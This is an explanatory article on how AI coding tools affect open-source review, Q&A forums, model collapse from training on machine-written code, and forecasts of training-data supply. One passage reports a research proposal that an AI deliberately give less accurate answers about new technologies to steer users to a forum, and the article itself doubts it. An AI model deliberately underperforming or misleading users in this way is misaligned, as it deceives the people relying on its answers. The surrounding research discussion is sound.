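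Hardin's herders had no way to agree on limits. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented communities that sustained shared resources for a long time by making and enforcing their own rules. The researchers turn her eight principles into proposals for software projects. Contributors would have to state which AI tools they used, what they checked by hand and how they tested the change. For a bug fix, the project's tools would run the new test on the old code, where it should fail. Maintainers would return incomplete work and limit the rights of people who repeatedly broke the rules. They could also ask a newcomer to explain a change line by line.

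Most of these rules ask contributors to do work that would otherwise fall to the reviewer. In the example, the contributor would no longer submit her change if proving that it works took her more than another 25 minutes. But AI can fill in forms and write tests too, so contributors may find it easier to satisfy such rules without understanding their changes. A live walkthrough is harder to fake, but it also takes up a reviewer's time. These proposals have no results yet, and Baltes and colleagues want projects to measure review effort and defects before and after adopting them.

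Maintainers can also close their projects to outsiders, which the herders in Hardin's tragedy of the commons could not do with their pasture. The tragedy is therefore more likely to end in closed projects than in exhausted reviewers.

### A forum and the AI that learns from it

Question-and-answer sites need a different model because they become more useful as more people take part. In *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI*, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2024) model a forum and an AI company that compete for the same users over time. The AI learns from what people write on the forum and becomes outdated unless the company retrains it, and the company decides when to do so with its revenue in mind. Taitler and Ben-Porat show that every user can end up worse off than if the AI had never existed. The title refers to a traffic paradox in which a new road makes every journey slower because each driver takes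 the route that looks quickest.

In another invented example, a busy forum is worth 10 to each user. A new AI model trained on the forum's archive is worth 11, so everyone switches. With nobody posting, the model's knowledge goes out of date and its value drops to 6. Everyone would now prefer the busy forum, but an empty forum is worth only 2, so no one gains by going back alone. Each person made a sensible choice at every step, yet from the second period on they all get 6 instead of 10.

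This trap is worse than the decline in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* because nobody can revive a forum alone. That decline stops once the AI is bad enough that people prefer to find things out for themselves, which each person can do without the others. Stack Overflow seems to have lost some of its value in this way. Posting had already fallen by about 25 per cent relative to other forums by April 2023, and Learner reports that the response rate to questions, once around 80 per cent, has since halved. A programmer who gives up on AI and asks there today is less likely to get help than one who asked in 2022.

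In a later paper, *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI* (2025), Taitler and Ben-Porat suggest that the AI could avoid this outcome by deliberately giving cautious or less accurate answers about new technologies, so that users take those questions to the forum. People there answer them publicly, and the AI learns from the answers. Users are worse off at first, but the extra data can eventually benefit both them and the company. In the example, an AI that sent enough questions to the forum to keep it active might stay worth 11 instead of dropping to 6.

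In a competitive market, a company would find it hard to withhold answers in order to send programmers to a forum. If its assistant refuses to answer a question about a new library, the programmer can ask another, and the company loses a customer while all its competitors can learn from the forum. Deliberately inaccurate answers would also be hard to defend to paying customers. Saying "I don't know enough about this yet" would be more honest and might send people to the forum just as well.

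*From Competition to Collaboration* proposes a gentler arrangement, in which the AI company submits questions that its model handles badly and the forum decides which ones to publish. Neither side shares all its information with the other. A full list of the model's weak points would embarrass the company and help its competitors, and the forum may limit machine-submitted questions to protect its character. Volunteers would still have to be willing to answer the questions, and Stack Overflow contributors have already objected to working for AI companies without pay.

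All these forum models assume that the AI needs the forum. Johannes Wachs, who helped measure Stack Overflow's decline, used to ask whether AI models would get worse without it. He told Learner that he now thinks this is the wrong question, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic learn a lot from their users' private conversations. These companies therefore have less reason to hold back answers or help a forum survive.

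## Experiments that train models on machine-written code

The last claim in the feared loop is that models get worse as machine output makes up more of their training data. Researchers can test this by training models on machine-written text or code and measuring what they can do afterward. The results range from an almost complete loss of ability to large improvements, depending mainly on whether older human work stays in the training data and how the machine-written part is checked.

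### A bell curve that learns from itself

In the simplest case of model collapse, a model only has to learn a bell curve, such as the distribution of adults' heights. It takes *n* examples, calculates their mean and their variance (the average squared distance from the mean), and generates *n* new examples from the fitted curve. The next model learns only from the new examples, and the process repeats.

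A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so each model tends to underestimate the variance. The average loss is a fraction 1/*n* per round, and after *t* rounds the expected variance is

*σ*²(1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ,

where *σ*² is the variance of the original data. With *n* = 100, about 37 per cent remains after 100 rounds. The centre of the curve also wanders, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

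Most runs end up even narrower than this average, because a few keep a wide curve and pull it up. Half of all runs retain less than about 13 per cent of the variance. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that single runs are the right thing to study, because nobody can afford to train many sequences of large language models and average the results.

Statisticians often correct a variance estimate by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, but this doesn't prevent the collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the variance in an individual run still shrinks to zero, although *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) notes that the correction keeps the expected variance constant. The variance shrinks because random gains and losses multiply, so a fall of 50 per cent followed by a rise of 50 per cent leaves 75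 per cent of the original.

In code, the equivalent of variance is variety, including unusual algorithms and rarely used library functions. If one program in 5,000 uses a particular function, a random sample of 5,000 programs has a 37 per cent chance of containing no example of it. A model trained only on a sample that lacks the function will not learn it.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought this problem to wide attention in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data. They trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text and had it write a replacement for the whole dataset. They then trained the next model on the replacement and repeated the process. Later models predicted real text less well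 and produced some text that the first model would never have written. When the researchers kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in each round, the damage was minor.

Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse to errors from finite samples, from models that may be unable to represent the data exactly, and from imperfect training procedures. Sampling error matters much less with large datasets. With a million examples per round, the bell curve's expected variance after 100 rounds would still be 99.99 per cent of the original.

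The way a model generates its output can do more harm. A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most likely choices, and values below 1 make the output more predictable. At a temperature of 0.8, a bell curve loses 20 per cent of its variance every round, regardless of the number of examples, so about a third remains after five rounds.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

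In these examples, each model's output replaces most or all of the earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested adding the output to the earlier data instead. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data in this experiment came from machines. After each round, the latest model generated a new collection of the same size.

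The models made more errors on the original stories with every round when new machine-written stories replaced the old ones, but errors stayed level or fell when the researchers kept the old stories and added the new ones. The larger training set explains only part of this difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the data with a growing amount of machine-written text.

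The researchers also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let *E*₁ be the error of the first model. After *k* rounds the error is

*E*₁ × *k* if new data replace the old, and

*E*₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*²) if new data join the old.

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, replacing the data makes the error ten times as large, while adding to it makes it only 1.55 times as large. The output of round *i* makes up 1/*i* of the data at that point, so its noise shifts the model by only 1/*i* as much and adds only 1/*i*² as much to the squared error.

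Adding data gave less protection to models that generated pictures of faces, which still got slowly worse. They kept the main differences between faces, such as gender, but stopped producing details such as glasses and accessories. Similarly, a code model might stop using uncommon libraries while still doing well on common tasks.

Public code mostly accumulates, since archives keep old files when new ones arrive. But the proof assumes that what the model has to learn never changes. A model can still learn how to sort a list from human code written in 2020, but that code contains nothing about a library released last month. If agents write most of the early code that uses that library, there will be little early human code for archives to keep.

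### How much human work is enough

Corpus builders cannot reliably separate human from machine work, so Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a model that fits a bell curve to an unlabelled mixture of real and generated data. Each round adds a batch drawn partly from the real distribution and partly from the latest model. They proved that the estimates converge on the real distribution if every batch contains the same share of real data, however small. The share can even shrink towards zero, provided it shrinks slowly enough.

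If less than half of each batch of training data is machine-made, the model learns about as fast as it would from real data alone. Above half, it still learns, but more slowly. The equations imply that if nine-tenths of each batch is machine-made, halving the squared error takes about 32 times as much data, instead of twice as much. Agents already open more than 40 per cent of GitHub's pull requests, but the threshold of one half comes from an analysis of a bell curve, and nobody has shown that it applies to code.

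Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a conclusion that sounds much worse. They also studied regression, and found that even 1 per cent of synthetic (machine-made) data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. With plenty of data, the synthetic part adds an error of about

*p*² × *D*,

where *p* is the synthetic share and *D* measures how far the synthetic data differ from the real data. More data from the same mixture cannot remove this error.

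The formula also shows that the harm can be small. With a synthetic share of 1 per cent, the extra error is one ten-thousandth of what it would be with only synthetic data. With a share of 40 per cent, it is 16 per cent of that amount. So the "strong" collapse in the title means that the error persists, though it could be too small to notice.

This is compatible with the finding that adding data keeps errors bounded, because a bounded error need not fall to zero. The result differs from Turgeman and Tirer's because Dohmatob and colleagues assume a fixed source of synthetic data that never improves. In the bell-curve mixture, each new model learns from some real data, so the synthetic examples improve too.

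Public code contains the output of many models, which may learn from each other. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) represents such models as a network and finds that whether a model collapses depends on where its synthetic data comes from. A model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing, as long as the other model has stable sources of its own.

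Experiments with language models suggest that the kind of synthetic text also matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) examined a single round of training on synthetic data and rejected some of the broader claims about collapse. But models trained on mixtures that included machine-written textbooks did notably worse on other kinds of text, especially when the total amount of data was small.

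Some of the disagreement is over how to define model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, and the loss of rare cases. In one image experiment, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that adding data prevents collapse.

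Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic decline is unlikely, because the most alarming results come from experiments that discard all earlier data. They expect models to lose some rare cases, though they can't say how many. Two of the four researchers, Schaeffer and Koyejo, also worked on the earlier paper, so their position doesn't independently support it. But Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, warn that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and they describe recovery as nearly impossible.

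Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, in a simple mathematical model, complete collapse takes a number of training rounds proportional to the amount of data, so people could train trillions of models before noticing it. This is less reassuring than it looks because the calculation includes only errors from finite samples. A language model that systematically avoids unusual solutions, as it might when sampled at a low temperature, would lose variety far sooner. Still, language models have kept improving while machine-written text has spread, which is hard to reconcile with the most pessimistic predictions.

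### Five rounds of training on a model's own code

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, tested the loop on code using four models: SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts), Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion), StarCoder2 (3 billion) and Code Llama (7 billion). In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs from a fixed pool of prompts. A filter selected 5,000 of these programs, and the researchers trained the model further on them.

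The researchers compared five ways of choosing the programs. The first accepted everything. The next two were fixed checks, which do not depend on the model. One accepted any program that Python could compile, which is mainly a test of grammar, and the other rejected programs that were very short or repetitive. The last two were self-checks, in which the model wrote 20,000 programs and kept about a quarter, either those it found most predictable or those it rated most clearly as "good" rather than "bad".

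The main measure was HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems with thorough tests. This table gives the share that each model solved before the experiment and after the fifth round:

| HumanEval+ | Before | No filter | Compiles | Length and repetition | Most predictable | Rated good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 0.171 | 0.073 | 0.079 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.104 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.372 | 0.043 | 0.098 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.122 |
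| StarCoder2 | 0.274 | 0.104 | 0.085 | 0.092 | 0.085 | 0.122 |
| Code Llama | 0.287 | 0.134 | 0.171 | 0.110 | 0.134 | 0.159 |

The second measure was MBPP+, a set of tasks for beginners:

| MBPP+ | Before | No filter | Compiles | Length and repetition | Most predictable | Rated good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 0.294 | 0.019 | 0.034 | 0.069 | 0.032 | 0.058 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.582 | 0.082 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.071 |
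| StarCoder2 | 0.492 | 0.172 | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.066 |
| Code Llama | 0.388 | 0.214 | 0.090 | 0.132 | 0.175 | 0.148 |

Every model got much worse whichever filter was used, especially on harder problems. On LiveCodeBench, which uses problems from programming contests, Qwen2.5-Coder's score fell from 0.238 to zero when no filter was used.

Song and colleagues conclude that stable training of this kind needs checks from outside the model. Their final scores do not clearly support this, and they acknowledge that no filter was best everywhere. On HumanEval+, three of the four models did best when they rated their own programs, and only Code Llama did best when programs were filtered by whether they compiled. On MBPP+, the two smaller models did best with a fixed check, while StarCoder2 and Code Llama did best with no filter.

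The experiment's conditions are also much harsher than those in which public code accumulates. Each round's programs replaced the previous round's, and the main runs added no new human code. Each model trained only on its own output, and each round started from the model's previous version. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no leading company that makes its models by repeatedly training the previous one further.

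In a separate run, Song and colleagues used fresh, verified examples for 5 per cent of the training data. The model ended with 18 per cent of its starting score, compared with 25 per cent with a filter but no fresh data, and 36 per cent with neither. This doesn't show that fresh data are useless, because in Turgeman and Tirer's mixture such a small share would take far more than five rounds to have much effect, even if all the earlier data were kept.

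The researchers also did not train the same models in the same way on 5,000 programs written by people, so the paper doesn't show how much of the damage comes from machine-written code. Without a filter, three of the four models had about two-thirds or more of their total drop in HumanEval+ score in the first round, before the loop could compound its errors. Some of that early drop may come from training repeatedly on a small set of programs, whoever wrote them.

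### A check that approves everything

Song and colleagues also prove a theorem about how self-checks can fail. Let *p*(*c*) be the probability that a model writes program *c*, and *r*(*c*) the probability that the filter accepts it. The program's share of the training data is then

*q*(*c*) = *p*(*c*) × *r*(*c*) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the filter's overall acceptance rate. If the filter treats everything the model writes alike, *r*(*c*) equals *Z* for every program. The two cancel, leaving *q*(*c*) = *p*(*c*), and the model trains on exactly the mixture it would have had with no filter.

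A useful filter has to accept good programs more often than bad ones. Suppose 30 per cent of a model's programs are good. If the filter accepts 80 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones, good programs make up 63 per cent of the training data. If it accepts 90 per cent of both, the share stays at 30 per cent.

The researchers argue that self-checks drift towards this second case. As a model's code gets worse, what it treats as normal code changes too, so it becomes more confident in bad programs. They report that the model's ratings of its own programs rose while its benchmark scores fell.

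The experiment's self-check ranked the programs and always kept the top quarter, so it could not approve everything, but it could still fail if the ranking had nothing to do with quality. There is some evidence of this in the fifth round for Qwen2.5-Coder, when 32.0 per cent of the programs the model rated highly passed a check that ran them, compared with 33.4 per cent with no filter and 89.8 per cent with the compilation filter. Yet the model trained on the programs it rated highly scored higher on HumanEval+ than the one trained with the compilation filter, so whether the training programs ran was a poor guide to what the model learned.

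The paper's looser measure of whether code runs is also generous, because it passes programs that stop when Python cannot import a library. In a sample of 500 programs from a run with the compilation filter, 89.4 per cent passed after ten rounds, but only 11.4 per cent of the 500 ran without an error. The other 78 per cent stopped at a failed import. The library may have been missing from the test machine, or the model may have invented it.

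The theorem does not explain why the models got worse. A perfect learner trained on data with the same mixture as its own output would stay as good as it was. The decline must come from finite samples and imperfect training, which a useless filter does not correct.

### How firm the rankings are

The fall from the starting scores is far too large to be chance, but chance could explain the differences between filters. Song and colleagues say they scored 200 answers to each problem, but every HumanEval+ score they report matches a whole number of problems out of 164. That would be very unlikely unless each model had answered each problem once. If so, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 16 problems after compilation filtering and 20 after rating its own code, and chance could easily move either score by four problems.

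The ranking also depends on when the experiment stops. After the first round, Qwen2.5-Coder scored highest by a wide margin with no filter, at 0.262. After the fourth, it scored 0.128 with no filter, 0.134 with the compilation filter and 0.085 when it rated its own programs. After the fifth, the unfiltered score had dropped to 0.043 and the self-rated score had risen to 0.122.

Another of the paper's tests supports the same conclusion. The researchers randomly reversed some of the compilation filter's decisions. With no reversals, Qwen2.5-Coder kept 23 per cent of its starting score on the original HumanEval. It kept 4 per cent with 5 per cent of decisions reversed, but 26 per cent with 20 per cent reversed. A worse filter should not help, so the results probably vary a lot from run to run, and the main comparisons appear to use only one run each.

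The experiment is therefore good evidence that a small model gets worse when it trains repeatedly on its own loosely filtered code, but it doesn't reliably show which of these filters is best.

### Code that has to pass tests

None of the filters in the main experiment checked whether a program did what its prompt asked. A test suite checks this by running the program on inputs with known correct answers. In the earlier example, where 30 per cent of programs were good, suppose the tests accept every good program and only 5 per cent of the bad ones. Good programs then make up 90 per cent of the training data. A compiler that accepts every good program and 85 per cent of the bad ones would raise their share only to 34 per cent.

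Song and colleagues' own review of earlier work includes several successful uses of machine-written code. SelfCodeAlign (2024) trains a model on its own output after running the code to check that it works. Magicoder (2024) has a GPT model write programming problems based on fragments of real code. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model solved 70.7 per cent of HumanEval, while Code Llama, at the same size, solved 32.8 per cent before the experiment. Magicoder's success shows that a model can learn from code written by a different and stronger model. But it doesn't show that a model can keep improving on its own output.

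Reinforcement learning on tests comes closer to showing that. Training makes attempts that pass the tests more likely and failed attempts less likely. The method in DeepSeek-R1 (2025) compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below it. The method scales these differences and uses them to adjust the model.

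If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A filter that approves everything has the same problem. Developers therefore need tasks that the model passes on only some of its attempts.

The models in Song and colleagues' experiment learned only by copying programs that passed a filter, whereas a model trained with reinforcement learning also learns from its failures. DeepSeek-R1, trained with rewards that included automatic checks, reached about the 96th percentile on Codeforces, a programming contest site. RLEF (2025) also uses reinforcement learning, with feedback from running code. Real pull requests can supply the tasks, as they did for *SWE-Universe*.

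These methods work because running a program provides information that was not already in the model. If an agent installs a library released last month and calls one of its functions, the result shows what it does, even if nobody has written about it. Machine-written code that an agent has tested against the library can therefore teach a later model something new. Contest problems are an unusually easy case, though, because they have clear instructions and definite answers.

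### What tests cannot check

Tests cover only the inputs someone thought to include. Qi and colleagues ran merged code changes written by AI agents and found that nearly half altered the program's behaviour on inputs the tests didn't cover. A model trained on such code can learn to pass tests while making the same unnoticed mistakes.

Song and colleagues define good code much more broadly than their experiment could measure. They say code should give the right answer, handle unusual inputs without crashing, and be fast, secure, readable and easy to maintain. Developers can automatically test speed and look for known security flaws, but it is much harder to write a test for whether the next maintainer will understand the code or whether a new feature fits the project's design.

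A test also can't show that anyone wanted the change. The fixes for a non-existent bug at tldraw could have passed every test in the project even though they were worthless.

A test is an independent check on a model's code only if it doesn't contain the same error. For example, a model that wrongly treats every year divisible by four as a leap year may write both a program with that error and a test that expects 1900 to be a leap year. The faulty program would then pass. People can prevent this by writing some of the tests themselves or by comparing the results with those of a program they already trust.

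Tests also don't preserve variety, because a thousand nearly identical solutions to a task can all pass. Reinforcement learning can even reduce variety, since a model that has found one reliable solution gets no extra reward for finding another. The loss of rare approaches, the part of model collapse that Schaeffer and colleagues take most seriously, could therefore continue while test scores improve.

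### What merged machine code would add

A merged pull request from an agent can add much more information to a training corpus than a program a model wrote from a stock prompt. The issue may describe a problem that a real user had, the tests show what should now work, and the review may explain why the maintainer rejected an earlier version. Because the maintainer is not the model being trained, the decision to merge is a fixed check. The maintainer can also judge things that tests can't, such as whether the project needs the change.

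The better a maintainer separates good changes from bad ones, the more her merge decisions improve the mix. If 60 per cent of agents' changes are good, and she merges 80 per cent of the good ones and 40 per cent of the bad ones, 75 per cent of the merged changes are good. If she merges both at the same rate, the share stays at 60 per cent. Duma and colleagues found that many agent pull requests have no recorded review, so corpus builders cannot assume that merged changes were carefully checked.

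Song and colleagues prove that an AI reviewer gives nearly the same training data as a human one if their decisions are close enough. For example, if the AI's chance of accepting each program is within 5 percentage points of the human's, and the human accepts at least half of what the model writes, then at most a tenth of the training mixture differs. In practice, it is hard to know whether a reviewer meets this condition for every possible program, and an AI reviewer that learned from the same code as the agent may overlook the same faults.

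A corpus that adds merged machine-written code to the existing human code would resemble the settings where researchers find bounded errors much more than Song and colleagues' loop. It would keep the old human work, include output from many models, and contain new problems from people who use the software. Machine-written programs in personal repositories are riskier because often only the owner has looked at them. Corpus builders could run any tests that come with these programs, but passing them proves less if the same agent wrote both the tests and the code.

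None of these studies trained a model on merged agent pull requests and compared it with one trained on the same amount of human-written code. A fair comparison would start both models from the same older corpus and give them the same amount of training. Researchers would need to test them on recent libraries and unusual tasks as well as standard problems, because a loss of variety might not show up in the average score.

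## Forecasts of training-data supply and the need for new human code

Even if training on public code keeps working, AI developers could run out of public text and code they have not already used. Forecasts of when this might happen compare how much people have written with how much developers want to train on. They mostly ignore the age of the material, but a model trained on plenty of old code can still have little information about a library released last month.

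### How Epoch AI estimated the supply

The best-known forecast comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) predicted that developers would be using all high-quality public text by 2024. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) revised their method and moved the most likely date to 2028, with an 80 per cent chance that it falls between 2026 and 2032.

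They began by estimating how many web pages Google's index contains. If a word appears on one page in 1,000 in a large sample of the web, and Google finds 250 million pages with that word, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The researchers repeated this with 100 words of varying frequency and got a median estimate of 250 billion. The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which allowed for the uncertainty in each number, gave a median of 510 trillion tokens and a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

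Much of that text is of little use for training. Based on filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues judged that, after removing duplicates, developers could use 10 to 40 per cent of it without making their models much worse. Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Each repeat teaches a model less than fresh text would, but the researchers assumed that repeated training on a collection could be as useful as training once on three to five times as much text.

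For example, keeping a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens leaves about 100 trillion, and counting those as three times as many gives about 300 trillion. This matches the 2024 forecast's estimate of the "effective stock", which has a 90 per cent range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

### When demand would catch up

The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. Across about 80 language models published since 2010, the size of training sets had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year. If that continued, the year *t* in which a single training run would need the whole effective stock follows from

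10 × 2.4^(*t* − 2024) = 300,

which gives *t* ≈ 2028.

Villalobos and colleagues also made a projection from computing power, because developers can't keep enlarging their training sets without more of it. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about *C* = 6*ND* arithmetic operations. Earlier research found that a fixed budget goes furthest with about 20 tokens per parameter, so *N* = *D*/20 and

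*D* = √(20*C*/6).

A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would therefore need about 400 trillion tokens. The final forecast weights this projection and the historical trend equally.

Many developers use more than 20 tokens per parameter because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. A developer who uses 100 times as many tokens per parameter with the same computing power needs ten times as much data. The forecast date would then be 2025.

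After that date, developers could no longer make a training set much bigger by adding unused public text. The text they had already used would still be available to later models, unlike the gold in the "literal gold rush" to which Tamay Besiroglu, one of the researchers, compared the situation (PBS, 2024). Developers could also train a larger model on the same data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would be equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computing power before the gains levelled off.

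Demand grows so fast in this forecast that the amount people publish hardly affects the date when developers run short of text in general. Doubling the effective stock would delay that date by less than ten months. The researchers assume the web grows by 0 to 10 per cent a year. If growth fell from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent for four years, the stock would be about 9 per cent smaller and the date would arrive about six weeks sooner. Maintainers who close their projects, or programmers who stop asking questions, therefore make almost no difference to the date.

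### How much code there is

The headline estimate covers text on web pages and doesn't count code separately. The closest measure of the stock of code is the size of the corpora that developers have described, which shows only how much they found and kept. The Stack v2 had 775 billion tokens of source code, and Reflection trained its Beam model on 3.6 trillion distinct tokens, including web pages about programming. Beam's total is only about a thirtieth of the 100 trillion tokens of usable web text in the example above.

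Code could therefore run short before text does. Beam trained on its 3.6 trillion tokens of code 2.3 times on average, which is equivalent to about 8.3 trillion tokens of new code if the repeats were nearly as useful as new data. If repetition can make those 3.6 trillion tokens worth three to five times as many, the limit is equivalent to between 11 trillion and 18 trillion new tokens. A developer that started from Beam's level and increased its use of code by a factor of 2.4 a year would reach that limit in four to eleven months.

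This calculation is rough because it applies to code a limit on repetition that was estimated from text, and it assumes that the developer finds no more code. Reflection may have discarded a lot of usable material, and other companies may have bigger collections. Contributions to public projects on GitHub have more than doubled in a year, although filters would remove much of the new volume. Still, the calculation suggests that a distant date for running out of text doesn't mean that code will last as long.

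A shortage of text could increase the demand for code. Villalobos and colleagues cite research in which repeating data and adding code made up for cutting the text by as much as 75 per cent. A developer who has run out of new web pages may therefore want a larger share of code in the training data to support abilities unrelated to programming.

### How the forecast has held up

The 2022 version underestimated the supply of high-quality text. Villalobos and colleagues had counted about 10 trillion tokens, half from the web and half from sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web pages could train a better model than curated collections. This finding multiplied the estimate by five, and the discovery that models can learn from several passes over the same data multiplied it again by two to five. The estimate grew because developers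 had learned to use more of the existing text, not because people had written much more in those two years.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much such improvements matter. They chose a published training method and a public corpus to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. With the newest corpus, a model needed about one-twelfth as much computing power to reach the same score as with the oldest. The newest training method reduced the computing power needed only to about a quarter. The 2019 corpus had 9 billion tokens, from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The later ones drew on the whole web, with filters that predicted which pages would improve a model.

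Their tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions, so the figures are weak evidence about code. Patel and Han also expect filtering to matter less for large models, which can absorb a lot of mediocre text. But the result shows why counting pages is not enough to estimate the supply of training data. Better filtering cannot keep extracting more from the same pages forever, so the gains might eventually stop. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can take over at that point.

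Epoch AI has since become less worried. Its September 2025 report, *AI in 2030*, projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the computing power of the largest models at the time. By the formula above, that would take about 32 times as much data. Epoch AI expects that finding this data could be a challenge, but that developers should be able to overcome it with synthetic data and data such as images and video. By contrast, Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that forecasts of very rapid progress overlook several such obstacles. The two disagree most about fields where a machine cannot check its own work, and programming is one of the easier fields to check.

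The 2028 date is still uncertain, and outsiders can't easily check the assumptions behind it. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that GPT-4's developers had not reported the size of its training set. Patel and Han write that frontier models now use up to 100 times the efficient number of tokens per parameter. If that were typical, then under the forecast the limit should have arrived in 2025 and progress in pretraining should have become harder, but at OpenAI it became faster.

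### OpenAI's prediction loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which records how well the company's pretrained models predict code before any further training. Pachocki proposed that AI companies use this measure to compare their progress and agree on safety standards. The record is also some of the best public evidence about whether pretraining has run out of useful data.

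The measure is the model's average surprise at each token. The model sees some text and gives a probability to every possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the loss over *n* tokens is

*L* = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ).

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains a language model's loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate", where *p* is the probability the model gave to "chocolate" after reading the first three words. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over the tokens predicted. If a model gave the right tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its loss would be about 0.77, and a perfect predictor's loss would be zero.

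GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to OpenAI's figures listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model whose loss was about 0.76. At these losses, the models typically gave the right token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent, respectively.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the pretraining loss of 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a study for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. All 13 were tested on the same files from OpenAI's own codebase, which the company had kept out of training. The researchers fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

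If OpenAI had run out of useful data, each new model would have had less to learn beyond what its predecessor had learned, and the loss on code should have levelled off rather than continuing to fall. OpenAI's competitors don't seem to have run out either. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time.

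### Other explanations for the faster fall

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the record relies on a small set of test files, and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have affected the scores. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

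The steep part could also be OpenAI catching up. Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In *gw's Shortform*, a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and had a lot of unused computing power available. The timing fits, since OpenAI's president described a model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research.

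If gw is right, the slow years did not indicate a data shortage, though they would have seemed to at the time, and the fast year did not indicate that data was abundant. Once OpenAI had caught up, the loss could flatten again, possibly because of a shortage. The record is therefore good evidence that data supply was not already a limit in 2026, but weak evidence about 2028.

Some of the fall in loss could have happened without any new data, because a developer can lower the loss with a fixed body of text, up to a point, by training a bigger model on it. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against the amount of computing used in training, which OpenAI did not give.

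Lower loss also does not measure everything that programmers care about. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that have roughly the same loss but score 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and does not affect the loss. Conversely, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke its earlier trend in 2026 when two broad indexes of capability did not. METR's researchers offer the hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

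### Why falling loss doesn't make human code dispensable

All 13 models learned from a stock of code that people had built up over decades, and OpenAI did not train a model without human code for comparison. A lower loss shows that the company got more out of that stock, added to it, or both. Any additions may include human work that outsiders cannot see, such as private code the company has bought and its users' sessions.

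The test files also all belong to OpenAI, so a model may get better at predicting the company's habits and internal libraries without getting better at a language the company never uses. If AI tools wrote some of those files, a later model trained on similar machine-written code might predict them better for that reason alone. OpenAI has not published anything that shows whether this happened, but it would be worth checking before anyone uses the measure to judge the quality of training data.

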